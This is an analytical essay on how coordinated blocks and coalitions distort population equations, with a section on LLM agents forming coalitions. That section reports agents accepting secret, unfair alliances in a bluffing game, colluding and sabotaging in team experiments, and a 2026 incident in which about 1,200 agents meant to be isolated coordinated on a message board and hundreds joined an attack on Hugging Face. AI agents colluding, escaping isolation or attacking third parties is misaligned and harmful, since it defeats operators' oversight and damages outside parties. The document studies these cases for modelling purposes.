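In a large, well-mixed population, a single agent has little effect on the average. The small effects of agents that act together can add up, even if all other agents respond only to the shares. Whether the population equation still works depends on the size of the group and on how its members come to act together.

### The noise that a block adds

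Suppose a fraction α of N agents forms a block whose members all make the same choice, while the other agents choose independently. The block picks option A with probability p, and so does each of the other agents. The expected share of agents choosing A is p, as it would be without the block.

The independent agents make (1 − α)N separate choices, each of which moves the share by 1/N. Their part of the variance is therefore p(1 − p)(1 − α)/N. The block makes one choice that moves the share by α, which adds p(1 − p)α². In total, the variance of the share is

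p(1 − p)·[(1 − α)/N + α²]

As N grows, the first term vanishes, but the second stays the same as long as the block keeps its share of the population. Two agents drawn at random move together only if both belong to the block, so their covariance C tends to α²p(1 − p) and asymptotic independence fails.

The *effective population size* is the number of fully independent agents whose share would vary by the same amount. It equals 1 divided by the term in square brackets:

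| Block's share of the population | Effective size for N = 1,000 | Effective size for N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No block | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 917 | 9,902 |
| 5% | 290 | 400 |
| 20% | 25 | 25 |
| 30% | 11 | 11 |

The effective size can be far below the number of independent decision-makers. In the Sybil attack, where one attacker controlled 300 of 1,000 names, there were 701 independent decision-makers, but the share varies as much as it would with 11 agents.

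Looser coordination reduces the effective size less. If each member of a 20% block follows the common choice half of the time and otherwise chooses for itself, the effective size for N = 1,000 is 91 instead of 25. Many small blocks also reduce it less than one large block does. A population made up entirely of coordinated pairs has an effective size of N/2, which still grows with N. A single block roughly doubles the variance once it has about √N members, which is 32 agents out of 1,000 or 1,000 out of a million.

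### When the average gives the wrong outcome

In a linear model, the block affects only the spread of results across runs. Suppose the share x of agents using A follows dx/dt = g − hx, where g and h are constants. Averaging both sides over many runs shows that the expected share follows the same equation, however strongly the agents' choices are correlated.

With a contact term such as x(1 − x), correlation does cause an error, as in the derivation of the population equation. But when a block makes up 20% of the population and p = 1/2, the correlation lowers the term's average only from 0.25 to 0.24, so the equation is still a fair approximation at that moment.

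The error can be much larger if the population has two stable states. Suppose that all agents end up using A if more than half start with A, and all end up using B otherwise. Each agent has a 45% chance of starting with A. An equation for the average starts at 45% and predicts that all agents end up using B. For 1,000 independent agents, this prediction is wrong in fewer than one run in 1,000.

Now let 20% of the agents start as a block. If the block picks A, A's expected starting share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 56%, and A almost always wins. If the block picks B, that share is 36%, and B almost always wins. So A wins in about 45% of runs, and a larger population doesn't change this. A block of 5% can raise A's expected share only to 47.75%, so A wins in about 3% of runs at N = 1,000 and almost never in a very large population. In this example, a block can decide the outcome in the large-population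 limit only if it holds more than about 9% of the population.

If the modeller knows the block's choice and starts the equation from 56% or 36% accordingly, it again predicts the right winner, because the remaining agents are independent of one another. The block's choice plays the same role as common noise.

### Committed minorities

A *committed minority* always promotes the same option. Because its choice is certain, it adds no noise, but it does change the population equation itself.

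*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) calculates the effect for a simple naming game. Each agent knows word A, word B or both. In each encounter, a speaker says one of its words to a listener. If the listener already knows the word, both keep only that word. Otherwise, the listener adds it. A fraction α of the agents always says A and never learns B, and the rest start with only B.

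Let a, b and u be the shares of uncommitted agents who know only A, only B and both words, so that a + b + u = 1 − α. The population equation is

da/dt = u² + au − ab + (3/2)αu

db/dt = u² + bu − ab − αb

The last term in each line comes from the committed block. An agent that knows only B learns A when it listens to a committed agent. An agent that knows both words drops B whenever it listens to a committed agent and half the time when it speaks to one, which gives the factor 3/2.

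To find the resting points, let z = b + u be the share of agents who still know B. Setting db/dt to zero gives b = z². Then da/dt is zero only if z = 0, which is consensus on A, or if

z³ − (2 − α/2)z + 1 + α/2 = 0

For small α, this equation has two solutions between 0 and 1. The larger one is a stable state in which most agents still use only B, and the smaller one is unstable. As α grows, the two solutions approach each other, and they meet and disappear at α ≈ 9.8%, when about 65% of the population knows only B. With slightly more committed agents, consensus on A is the only steady state, and B dies out.

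Below this tipping point, a finite population can still switch to A by chance, but Xie and colleagues found that the average time this takes grows exponentially with N. Above it, the time grows only as log N. They also calculated the probability distribution over states for a population of 100 with 9% committed agents that has not yet reached consensus. The distribution has two peaks, one near the mixed state and one near consensus on A, so an average over runs would again describe neither state.

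The equation contains only the number of committed agents and the word they use, so it is the same whether they belong to one organisation or happen to be equally stubborn.

### Critical sizes for language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention among language-model agents. All uncommitted agents started with a memory that contained only the established word. The "strong" word in the table is the one that populations of the same model more often chose when they started without a convention:

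| Model | Agents in total | Committed agents needed against the strong word | Against the weak word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weak word without outside pressure, while overturning Llama 2's strong word took a coordinated group that made up a majority of the population. The threshold differs between language models, and even between the two words within one model.

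These numbers are rough because each comes from only ten runs, or three for Llama 3 70B, and one agent in a group of 24 is 4% of the population. The block also had to succeed within 30 rounds, except with Llama 3 70B. A smaller block might have succeeded with more time, since small groups can switch by chance.

Percentages from small groups may not carry over to large ones either. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that the critical share changes with population size and then levels off. For large populations, they extended the population equation for agents with memories:

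dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j) + α·Σᵢ xᵢQₖ(i)

Here xₖ is the share of uncommitted agents with memory k, and these shares add up to 1 − α. Pₖ(i, j) has the same meaning as before, and Qₖ(i) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting a committed agent. With two words and a memory of three encounters, there are only 85 memory states. The equation reproduced the stable critical shares from the simulations.

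The share of agents needed to replace one word with another can depend heavily on which word the population already uses. In large populations of agents running a DeepSeek model, 3% of the agents were enough to replace one emotion word with another, but the reverse change required more than 63%.

A block can sometimes succeed with fewer members by changing its word midway. In a calculation for a Qwen model with three words, a block needed 17% of the population to replace one word directly with the target. A block of 14% succeeded by promoting the third word briefly, then switching to the target. If it switched too early, the old word survived, and if it switched too late, the third word took over. Coordination matters here because agents who were merely stubborn would not all switch at the right moment. The modeller can still use the equation by changing Qₖ(i) at the scheduled time. Flint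 and colleagues found opportunities to succeed with a smaller block in this way in fewer than one in five of the transitions they examined.

### Where the block sits

These equations assume that everybody is equally likely to meet the committed agents. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 agents, with policies measured from language models, on fixed networks. In the network where links were most unequally distributed among agents, the median critical share was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they held the least connected positions.

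Most of this difference disappears when we count encounters instead of agents. Every link was equally likely to be used, so an agent's share of encounters is proportional to its number of links. The best-connected agents had about six times the average number of links, and the least connected had about half the average. The committed agents therefore filled roughly 16% to 17% of the places in encounters in all three cases. These percentages are calculated from medians over many models and word pairs, but they suggest that a modeller should count a block's share of encounters rather than its share of agents.

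This correction cannot account for permanent neighbours. In a network where every agent has four links, a randomly placed block has the same share of encounters as in a well-mixed population. Yet with Phi-4, the median critical share for overturning a strong word was 13% in that network and 29% with even mixing. With Llama 3.1 70B, it was 31% in the network and 24% with even mixing. An equation for a well-mixed population can therefore overstate or understate how many committed agents it takes to overturn a word.

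### Alliances in social dilemmas

A coalition can also respond to what outsiders do. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, studied how much control this gives it over their payoffs. A *zero-determinant strategy* is a rule for a repeated game that forces a linear relation between a player's own average payoff and that of the others, whatever the others do. If all members of an alliance use the same such rule, the relation has the form

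π_out = s·π_ally + (1 − s)·l

where π_out and π_ally are the average payoffs of outsiders and allies. The alliance chooses the slope s and the baseline l within limits that depend on the game and on its size. With s = 1, both groups earn the same on average. If l is the payoff when everybody defects and s is between 0 and 1, the alliance is extortionate: outsiders get only a fraction s of what the allies gain above that level. With s = 0, the outsiders' average payoff is fixed at l.

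Take a public goods game in which each contribution costs 1, and the group multiplies the total by r and divides it equally among all players. If outsiders contribute a fraction x of the time and allies a fraction y, the outsiders earn on average

r·[αy + (1 − α)x] − x

Suppose the alliance wants to keep them at zero, the payoff when nobody contributes. Even if the allies contribute nothing, outsiders earn [r(1 − α) − 1]x, which is positive if r(1 − α) is above 1. The outsiders can then profit from one another's contributions, and the alliance cannot prevent it. It therefore needs a share of at least

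α ≥ (r − 1)/r

Hilbe and colleagues prove that this share is also sufficient, and that beyond it there is no limit to extortion. A smaller alliance may still be able to fix the outsiders' payoff at some level above zero. In large groups, their formulas give the following minimum shares:

| Multiplier r | To fix the outsiders' payoff at some level | To hold it at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | 33% |
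| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% |

These shares do not shrink as the group grows, so the number of allies required grows in proportion to N. A lone player can also force a linear relation in a large group, but it merely adjusts its own contributions to those of the others and has hardly any influence over them. With r = 2, it can earn at most about twice as much as they do on average, by never contributing.

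An alliance's power also depends on the game. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone receives a benefit if at least one player volunteers, at a cost to each volunteer. Any outsider can secure the benefit minus the cost by volunteering, which limits how much even a large alliance can extort. The alliance can fix an outsider's payoff only if it includes every other player.

The allies can coordinate without identifying individual players. Each cooperates with a probability that depends only on its own last action and on how many others cooperated in the last round. Under one fair rule, for example, this probability equals the share of the other players who just cooperated. The allies use the same rule but make their random choices separately. If the outsiders also respond only to shares, a population equation that treats allies and outsiders as separate classes can describe a large group.

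### Teammates that recognise one another

Other coalitions work only if members can tell whom they are facing. In 2004, organisers repeated Robert Axelrod's computer tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, adding noise that could cause programs to misread moves. The University of Southampton (2004) described its winning entry as a way for programs to collude rather than compete. According to the press report *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, the Southampton team submitted 60 of the 223 entries, and its programs played a known series of five to ten moves so that they could recognise each other. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* that coordination after this opening increased the chance that one of the team's programs would win.

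Princeton CITP's *Tit for Tat* lists the standard payoffs. Two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets nothing. Suppose 59 team members let one favoured program exploit them after the opening moves. That program then earns 5 points per move instead of 3 against 59 of its 222 opponents, which raises its average by about half a point per move. The gain would be about the same in a field ten times as large with ten times as many team members.

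Every program played every other, so the matching was even. But a Southampton program treated its teammates differently from strangers, and an equation that applied one rule to all its opponents would leave out this difference.

The signal also works only if all the opening moves come from the same opponent, so no program could have identified a teammate if the organisers had changed opponents after every move. A stranger who plays at random matches a five-move signal about 3% of the time and a ten-move signal about 0.1% of the time, so a longer signal produces fewer false matches. But noise is more likely to corrupt a longer signal. If noise changes one move in ten, a five-move signal arrives intact 59% of the time and a ten-move signal 35% of the time.

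A program needs to know only whether its opponent is on the team, not which member it is. So if members can identify one another reliably, a modeller who knows which programs are on the team can keep the equation and give each program one label for team membership. The modeller may need labels for several teams, because Slany and Kienreich report in *Mr. Nice Guy and the Cosa Nostra* that they also entered a team of cooperating strategies in 2004 and 2005.

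### Blocks held together by trust

A modeller can write a block into the equation if its membership and its rule of behaviour are known. Changes in membership are not a problem in themselves. Suppose that each member recruits outsiders at rate λ through random encounters and leaves at rate μ. In a large population, the block's share then follows

dα/dt = λα(1 − α) − μα

which has the same form as the equation for a spreading convention. Joining can also depend on a public reputation, because that reputation is part of each agent's state.

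The difficulty begins when agents join an alliance because they trust particular members. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) models how alliances form. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* explains that this model uses a table of how willing each individual is to help every other individual in a conflict, and that the entries change with experience. Like the image matrix, the table has a separate entry for each ordered pair of agents. Hilbe and colleagues take the alliance as given rather than modeling how it forms.

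The shares of agents in each state cannot replace this table. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has mutual trust with exactly nine others, and that all agents connected by a chain of trust act as one. If the ties form closed groups of ten, the effective population size is 100. If the ties run between random agents, chains of trust almost certainly connect the whole population, and the effective size is 1. The shares in each state can be identical in both populations, in which case an equation for those shares would give the same forecast for both.

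## Coalitions that AI agents form by themselves

The equations for blocks and alliances take the group's membership as given, but language-model agents can also form groups that nobody assigned them to. Researchers have studied this in several experiments and one serious security incident. Much of the evidence could also be explained without coordination, since agents that run on the same model may act alike.

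### Acting alike without an agreement

In the game described in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), each agent can contribute up to 20 tokens to its group. In the baseline version, the agents could not talk to one another, and all members of a group ran on the same model:

| Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% |
| Gemini | 96% |
| DeepSeek | 64% |
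| Grok | 16% |
| Qwen | 0% |

A group of Claude agents and a group of Qwen agents both look like disciplined coalitions, although their members had no way to make an agreement. Suppose the six models are equally common and each agent chooses independently at its model's rate. For an observer who doesn't know which model a group uses, the choices of two of its members have a correlation of 0.71, while for an observer who knows the model, the correlation is zero.

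The model's cooperation rate corresponds to the random number p in de Finetti's theorem. A modeller can account for the similarity between agents that share a model by measuring each model's policy, as in the naming game. Coordination is the dependence between agents that remains once the policy is known. It can add variance that does not shrink as the population grows, and a modeller cannot detect it by measuring agents one at a time.

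An experimenter can try to distinguish agreement from similarity by cutting communication, which should end any coordination that relies on messages but leave similarity intact. Mixing different models should weaken similarity but not a working agreement. The experimenter can also swap two agents' names midway, which has an effect only if others treat those two differently. None of these tests is conclusive alone. The Southampton programs, for example, recognised one another by their moves, without messages.

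The distinction also matters for sellers in a market. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) cites earlier work on language-model agents by Fish and colleagues on collusive pricing, by Lin, Ojha and colleagues on market division, and by Agrawal and colleagues on sellers who coordinate in auctions. Prices can be high without an agreement, because copies of a model that avoids price wars will each keep their price high.

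Similarity alone is a poor explanation for why sellers divide a market. If two copies of an agent choose independently between two products, and each picks the first with probability p, they choose different products with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. To divide the market reliably, they need something that distinguishes them, such as a message or a record of who sold what before. Different production costs would also be enough, since each seller might specialise in what it makes more cheaply without considering the other. A divided market is therefore better evidence of coordination when the sellers have equal costs.

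### Groups that agents say they prefer

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) treat group formation as a *hedonic game*, in which an agent cares only about who is in its own group. They used six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, that had to divide themselves into groups to answer questions. In each round, every agent considered whether to stay in its group or leave, and one agent could move. A division is *Nash-stable* if no agent would rather join another group or be alone than stay where it is.

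The value of a group S to each member is v(S)/|S|, where |S| is the number of members and

v(S) = m(S) − 0.15·|S|^1.3

Here m(S) is the average of the highest scores any member has in each of three skills. The second term is the cost of coordinating.

Guo and colleagues ran 400 episodes under each of six conditions, 2,400 in total. The table shows three ways of asking agents for their preferences and a baseline that assigned groups at random:

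| Method | Stable divisions | Consistency of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Five-step prompt about groups | 73.2% | 0.86 |

The five-step prompt has the agent assess the members' abilities, how well they complement one another, the group's likely performance and the effort needed to coordinate, and then state a preference. Consistency is the probability that an agent gives the same answer when given the same comparison again. Guo and colleagues argue that stability depends mainly on consistency, because an agent whose preferences keep changing prevents the groups from settling.

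The study tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, without calculating whether moving would increase their value. Under its formula and listed skill scores, each agent has a value of at least 0.51 alone and less than 0.20 in any larger group, so the only stable division would leave every agent alone. The 73.2% therefore measures how often the agents were content with their groups, not how often the groups were worth forming.

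Similarity between the agents does not seem to explain the stability. With the five-step prompt, teams running on a single model reached stable divisions in 81.2% of episodes for Claude, 78.5% for GPT-4 and 62.3% for Llama. These average 74.0%, almost the same as the mixed team's 73.2%.

The results also do not require agents to track individuals, since they could judge one another by skill alone. The result may not extend to larger populations either. Guo and colleagues derive a lower bound of 35% for the five-step prompt, and each close decision contributes a factor of 0.86 to that bound. They count about five close decisions among six agents. Larger groups face more close decisions, which lowers the bound. All three models date from 2024.

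### Secret partners in a bluffing game

Zeng and Rudzicz studied alliances between competing agents. In their version of *Liar's Bar*, four players take turns laying cards face down and claiming that they match a target. Only the next player can challenge a claim, and losing a challenge raises a player's risk of elimination. The experimenters offered an agent either a private channel or private strategic hints, and described the offer as secret and unfair to the others. An agent that accepted had to name a partner, and the channel or hints became available only if the partner also agreed.

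Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Their choice of partner was often very uneven. The table shows offers of strategic hints in a group of four commercially served models:

| Agent that received the offer | Most frequent choice of partner | Offers that led to an alliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (97%) | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (95%) | 5% |
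| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 (99%) | 97% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every invitation, so most alliances proposed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 never formed. Three of the four agents were willing, so a willing agent that picked a partner at random would find another willing one two times out of three. A model based only on the share of willing agents would therefore get all three rates wrong.

Zeng and Rudzicz shuffled the list of partners for each offer, which rules out a habit of picking whoever was listed first. The agents may still have chosen by name or by model rather than by what a particular partner had done. If they chose by model, one class per model would again be enough.

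Zeng and Rudzicz had small open-weight models play sequences of 50 games and introduced the tools at game 20. With the private channel, allied agents challenged 30.7% of claims instead of 97.6%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. They bluffed only slightly more often. They made or repeated a promise not to challenge each other in 73.7% of their private messages and revealed their cards in 79.6%.

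This is good evidence of coordination, because the experiment included a control without the tools and the allied pairs combined different models, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. But the drop in challenges alone doesn't show whom the allies spared. While all four players remain, at most one of the two allies plays directly after the other. Even if that ally never challenged its partner, the pair's combined rate would fall only by about half. The larger drop means either that allies often faced each other after the others were eliminated, or that they also challenged outsiders less.

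The experimenters supplied the tool and proposed the alliance, so the study shows that agents will accept an alliance but doesn't show that they would invent one. Acceptance also depended on the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never accepted a private channel when the offer mentioned unfairness and used adversarial language, but accepted 100% of the time when both were removed. If 1,000 copies of that model received the same offer, one change of wording could switch them all from refusing to accepting. They would look like a coalition, but the modeller could treat the wording as common noise.

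Agents also appear to form alliances in a less restricted setting. *Human Values Matter* (2026) includes a log from a simulated community in which one agent sends another a gift to strengthen "our alliance" and plans a future attack with a third. The log illustrates what can happen when the agents lack benevolence as a value, but a single log isn't enough to tell how common such alliances are.

### Collusion in messages and in actions

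*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents on a cooperative team would favour one another if they could talk in private. In one setting, each agent picks a software task. The team earns points for completing tasks, especially urgent ones, and loses points when two agents pick the same task or an agent picks one it is poorly suited to.

They measure the damage to the team by its *regret*,

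Δ = F(x*) − F(x)

where F is the team's reward, x is the combination of choices the agents made and x* is the best combination. In practice, x* can also be what the same team does without collusion. To find out who benefits, Nakamura and colleagues calculate how much more reward each agent could have received by changing only its own choice. The *coalition advantage* is the average of this missed reward among outsiders minus the average among coalition members. It is positive if the members came closer to their own best options than the outsiders did.

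A language model also rated the agents' messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. Using both measures, Nakamura and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- In *prompted* collusion, the instructions tell coalition members to maximise their joint reward.
- In *unprompted* collusion, the agents have only the ordinary cooperative instructions but still favour one another.
- In *attempted* collusion, they plan to favour one another but their actions do not achieve it.

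The main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and compared the results with a team that had only a public one. It covered 19 models:

| Change from the control | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 | 15 |
| Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 | 15 |

Eleven out of 19 is weak evidence, since 19 coin tosses would give at least 11 heads about a third of the time. In a statistical test by Nakamura and colleagues across all models, the private channel raised the message rating by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval, −0.52 to 1.19, includes zero, so this test also showed no reliable effect on actions.

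Even the change in messages may be harmless. A score of 2 on one of the rating scales means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In the paper's example of unprompted messages, one agent tells the other which task it will take and suggests avoiding duplicates, which helps the whole team.

Nakamura and colleagues increased the number of random starting conditions for one model, GPT-4.1 mini, from 10 to 50 and found a significant rise in coalition advantage (p = 0.02). But they had picked this model because its effect looked large in the first 10, so they call the result exploratory.

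The control used the same models and instructions, so similarity cannot explain a difference between the two conditions. Secrecy could explain it, but so could the extra opportunity to communicate that the private channel gave the two agents. Giving them a second public channel instead would help separate these effects.

A modeller who bases population equations only on agents' messages may expect colluding agents to act as a block when they do not. Kimi K2 agents instructed to collude gained little, even when they could choose their tasks first. They did not take better options that were available to them.

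The power of a coalition also depended on who belonged to it. In a simulated hospital, Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to sabotage the team even though this would hurt them too. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies raised the team's regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 to 0.20 for coalitions made up only of departments. A modeller would have to track the members' roles as well as their number.

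In another test, several agents were told to spread the same false claim about one colleague, for example that it was away all week. The others' belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents spreading it, while the team's reward changed less. A forecast of the average reward could therefore be nearly right even if much of the team was wrong about one agent.

### The message board of July 2026

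METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger case. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on separate security exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident.

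The board grew quickly, with 53 agents posting within three hours of the first message and 76 within six. Participation in the attack rose even faster, from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough. For the 90% figure, METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

Independent decisions at a fixed rate cannot produce such a rise. If each of 533 agents joined independently with probability 20%, the share that joined would have a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points and would almost never exceed 30%. But the rise does not prove that agents responded to particular others. They could all have read the same announcement and reacted to it separately, which would again be common noise. The equation for a spreading convention, dx/dt = βx(1 − x), also produces a rise from 20% to 90%, over a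 time of about 3.6/β.

The messages give better evidence of identity tracking. Agents named themselves and addressed questions and requests to one another by name. One agent told the board's founder that it had the same task and a larger remaining budget. The founder sent it detailed notes and let it take over much of the research. While active, this successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. If 1,200 agents had been equally active, each would have sent 0.08%. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received assignments that originated with the successor, sometimes through intermediaries.

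Some agents also recruited others with little budget left, urging them to run experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks but would give the rest of the group information. An agent working alone for its own score would have no reason to do this. METR thinks agents of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's results alone, even with much more time.

A modeller who had tested the agents in isolation would have missed all this, because the test would have included no messages from other agents and the measured policy would therefore contain no response to them. Adding the board's latest announcement to every agent's state might be enough to predict how many would join. Predicting which agents would do which work would also require the requests and assignments sent to particular agents.

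The agents' similarity probably also made coordination easier. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents had set up another message board five hours before the main one, and METR saw evidence of another in June. Copies with the same problem may well come up with the same solution. METR also noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, and suggests that they shared context because they were copies working on similar tasks.

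The incident has no control group. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so the transcripts can't show what comparable agents did without it. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and those agents made some errors, so the percentages are estimates.

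Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same time, apparently because of an outside process, and activity fell sharply. All eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had exited by then. Because so many others stopped too, we cannot tell how much of the fall came from losing those particular agents and how much came from having fewer agents overall.

### Which studies separated similarity from coordination

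The studies differ in how far they can rule out similarity:

| Study | Comparison without communication | Mixed models | Treatment of names or membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* | Yes | Only in later versions | – |
| Guo and colleagues | Agents only stated preferences | Yes, compared with single-model teams | – |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | Yes, games without the secret tools | Yes | Order of possible partners shuffled |
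| Nakamura and colleagues | Private channel removed, public one kept | Mostly single-model teams | Pair with the private channel chosen at random |
| METR | No | About 5% of agents on a second model | Agents named themselves |

To test whether agents follow a particular partner during play, an experimenter could swap the names of an ally and an outsider halfway through a series of Liar's Bar games and close the private channel at the same moment. Shuffling a list or choosing a pair at random does not test this. If the remaining ally then spared the agent with its partner's old name, it would be tracking the name. If it kept sparing its real partner, it would have recognised that agent by its play. If it treated both alike before and after the swap, there would be no sign that it told them apart.

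## Exchangeability within groups when the whole population is not exchangeable

Once some agents have formed a coalition, swapping the labels of a member and an outsider changes the joint law of the population, but swapping two members or two outsiders may not. This weaker symmetry, a form of partial exchangeability, often lets a modeller keep population equations, with one set for each group instead of one for everybody.

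### Swaps within a class

Take 1,000 agents, 50 of whom belong to a coalition. Write X₁, …, X₅₀ for the members' states and Y₁, …, Y₉₅₀ for the outsiders' states. Graham (2007), in *Chaoticity for Multi-Class Systems and Exchangeability Within Classes*, calls such a population *multi-exchangeable* if

(X_σ(1), …, X_σ(50), Y_τ(1), …, Y_τ(950)) has the same law as (X₁, …, X₅₀, Y₁, …, Y₉₅₀)

for every permutation σ of the members and every permutation τ of the outsiders. The definition extends to any number of classes. It is a much weaker condition than full exchangeability, since only about one in 10⁸⁵ of the possible relabellings of 1,000 agents keeps the 50 members and the 950 outsiders apart.

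Suppose that each agent is in state A or B, and that m members and n outsiders are in A. Reordering within the two classes can turn any assignment of states with these counts into any other, so all of them are equally likely. Given m and n, each has probability

[m!(50 − m)!/50!] · [n!(950 − n)!/950!]

This is a product of one factor per class, so given the counts, the members' states are independent of the outsiders'. Graham proves the same for any number of classes and very general states. Given the empirical distribution of each class, the agents in a class are in a uniformly random order, independently of the other classes.

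If 40 of the 50 members and half the outsiders (475) are in A, a named member is in A with probability 80%. A named member and a named outsider are both in A with probability exactly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Two named members are both in A with probability (40/50) × (39/49), or 63.7%, slightly less than 0.8² = 64%. Learning that member 7 is in A lowers the probability for member 8 from 80% to 79.6% and leaves the probability for each outsider at 50%.

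The counts can depend on each other. If outsiders imitate the coalition, n tends to be high when m is high. But if outsider 300 always copies member 7, the population is not multi-exchangeable, because swapping members 7 and 8 changes the joint distribution.

### Two coupled equations

In the convention example, suppose the coalition's members have agreed to hold on to A for longer, but each decides separately when to give it up. Convention A still spreads by contact at rate β, but members return to B at rate γ₁ and outsiders at rate γ₂. Let x be the share of members in A and y the share of outsiders in A, so that the overall share is z = 0.05x + 0.95y. The population equations are

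dx/dt = βz(1 − x) − γ₁x

dy/dt = βz(1 − y) − γ₂y

For β = 2, γ₁ = 0.25 and γ₂ = 1, the shares in A settle at about 81% of members and 51% of outsiders, compared with 50% of everybody without a coalition. This gives a forecast of about 40 members and 488 outsiders in A. The equations also predict that members stay in A for about 4 units of time and in B for about 0.95, on average.

They do not predict which ten members are in B at a given moment, or which member converted which outsider. They give every member the same 81%, even if member 7 never leaves A and the other 49 return to B slightly more often. The forecast for the class could then be right while the forecast for member 7 was wrong. A modeller who asked what would happen if member 7 left the coalition would get the same answer as for any other member.

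### Large classes and classes that stay small

Graham also shows that, as every class grows without limit, the joint law of the agents converges if and only if the vector of the classes' empirical distributions converges. If each class's empirical distribution approaches a fixed one, all the agents become independent, including agents in different classes. A modeller therefore only has to check each class separately to prove independence, even if the classes strongly influence each other.

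Shares that converge to fixed numbers cannot remain correlated, but they can if their limits are random. For example, if the whole coalition tosses one coin and the outsiders follow it, the share in each class depends on the coin, and the two shares remain correlated however large the classes are.

A coalition might also stay at 50 members while the rest of the population grows. *Convergence of Multi-Class Systems of Fixed Possibly Infinite Sizes* (Graham, 2009) covers such mixtures of finite and infinite classes. The result is conditional on the empirical distribution of each finite class and the limiting distribution, which may be random, of each infinite class. Given these distributions, agents in a finite class behave like draws without replacement from its empirical distribution, agents in an infinite class are independent draws from its limiting distribution, and the classes are again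 independent of one another.

In the convention example, a coalition of 50 in an infinite population has no effect on the outsiders, and y returns to 50%. The members still differ from the outsiders, since 80% of members are in A on average. Their states also remain slightly dependent on one another, with a correlation of −1/49 between any two once we know how many members are in A.

These theorems do not guarantee that the equations are right in the long run. Tembine (2011), in *Large-scale games in large-scale systems*, applies the same symmetry to games under the name "indistinguishability per class" and warns that the result can depend on whether the population or the time goes to infinity first. Suppose outsiders imitate the coalition, while its members avoid whatever most outsiders do. The two shares may then cycle endlessly. In a finite population, chance gradually shifts the timing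 of the cycle until it is unpredictable. Two agents picked at random are then correlated, because both follow the same cycle. Tembine notes that this problem does not arise if the equations lead to a single resting point from every starting point.

The convention example does not meet that condition, because a population entirely in B stays there. Any finite population will eventually reach this state by chance, but with 1,000 agents and these rates, this would take so long that the 51% forecast is reliable in practice.

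### How many members the approximation covers

De Finetti's theorem treats the agents in a class as independent once their common distribution is known. For a finite class this is an approximation, and *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* explains its error with an urn. Given the empirical distribution of a class of n agents, observing k of them is like drawing k balls from an urn of n without replacement. The paper compares this with drawing k balls with replacement, where the draws are independent. The two procedures differ only if drawing with replacement produces the same ball twice, which happens with probability at most k(k − 1)/(2n).

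Diaconis and Freedman's bound of 2ck/n for c possible states applies within each class. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), they also give a bound of k(k − 1)/n for any number of states. Both limit the variation distance, which here is twice the largest difference in the probability of any event. For two states, the better of the two bounds gives these limits on the error in any probability:

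| Agents in the sample | Class of 50 | Class of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 25 | No useful limit | 0.05 |
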